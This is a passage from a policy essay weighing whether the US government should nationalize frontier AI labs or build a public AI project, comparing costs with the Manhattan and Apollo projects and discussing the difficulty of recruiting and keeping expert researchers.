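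Others want the state to build more of its own AI alongside private companies. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *National Security Case for AI* (2024) proposes public ownership and operation of parts of the industry, such as cloud computing. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, dismisses the plan as full of gaps and logical fallacies. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes calls for public involvement in models for nuclear fusion, codebreaking and defense. The template is the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company.

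A public model would probably trail the frontier, but building one would give government staff experience they could not get from testing. They would learn how training fails, which measurements are misleading and what a company could reasonably be expected to change. This would also help them judge private models, and building a public model would cost far less than taking over the industry.

### Money and people

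A national project would be expensive but affordable. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output in their peak years, or roughly $100 billion a year today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. That is 10,000 times CAISI's annual budget. It is also about the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a private data-center project, according to the same article. A government that spent at this level would therefore match one private program, and it would also need chips and data centers that companies already own.

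The US government's current AI purchases are tiny by comparison. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. Buying the companies would cost far more than running a project. OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion equals more than 12 years of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak rate. The article proposes taking the companies without payment, but the constitutional right to compensation would be a serious obstacle. It acknowledges that even France's Socialist-led government of the 1980s paid large sums to the owners of the companies it nationalized.

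A state-run project would have more trouble recruiting experts than getting money. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of them in construction and factories, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a few hundred researchers. Britain's AISI grew by roughly 35 technical staff a year between May 2024 and mid-2026. At that pace, a team of 300 would take more than eight years to build. A wartime budget would speed up recruitment, but the government would still need to hire most of its experts from AI companies.

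The government of the 1940s also began with more of the knowledge it needed than a government would today. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* stresses that the government started and oversaw the bomb project and understood the science. Most people who know how to train a frontier model now work for private developers, and a takeover would not automatically transfer their knowledge to the state.

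jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier lab, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that no written formula produces a leading model, and that a handful of researchers can determine whether a company stays at the frontier. Many of them already have tens of millions of dollars, and California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Meta offered huge pay packages to researchers from rival companies but, by early 2026, had not regained a place among the leaders.

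The essay describes a hypothetical case in which the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. Employees stop working late and write more defensive paperwork. Three or four senior people leave, their teams reorganize, and investors begin to worry about political interference. The government rescues the company in return for board seats and more classified work, which slows the company further. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. Aschenbrenner saw Lockheed Martin as a good model for the relationship between the government and AI companies, but in jhallard's scenario, working at Lockheed's speed ruins the company.

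This is a thought experiment, and the real Anthropic did better under pressure. It announced Mythos Preview less than six weeks after the Pentagon blacklisted it, and launched Mythos 5 in June. But the government never took over its research, so its success is weak evidence of how staff would behave after a takeover.

A single national project would also leave researchers with fewer places to work. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might be able to reserve most of the necessary computing power for itself, which would effectively end frontier training elsewhere in the country. Researchers could still retire, move abroad or put little effort into their work. Aschenbrenner expects the core team to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave." Although the government can punish researchers for revealing secrets, it has no practical way to make them produce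 good ideas.

Some AI researchers would join a state-run project willingly. Researchers have taken large pay cuts to work at AISI, and in July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked Washington for the capacity to slow automated AI research. Many of these people might work on a project that put safety first but refuse to join one designed to win a race.

The government would probably lose the fewest people if it left the companies' teams, managers and salaries in place and directed the work through contracts, as it does at most of its nuclear laboratories. Officials would then need their own experts to avoid depending on the contractors for technical advice. The government would also have to relax the rule that keeps foreign nationals out of CAISI. The wartime atomic program employed foreign nationals, including Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when his team in Chicago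 produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942.
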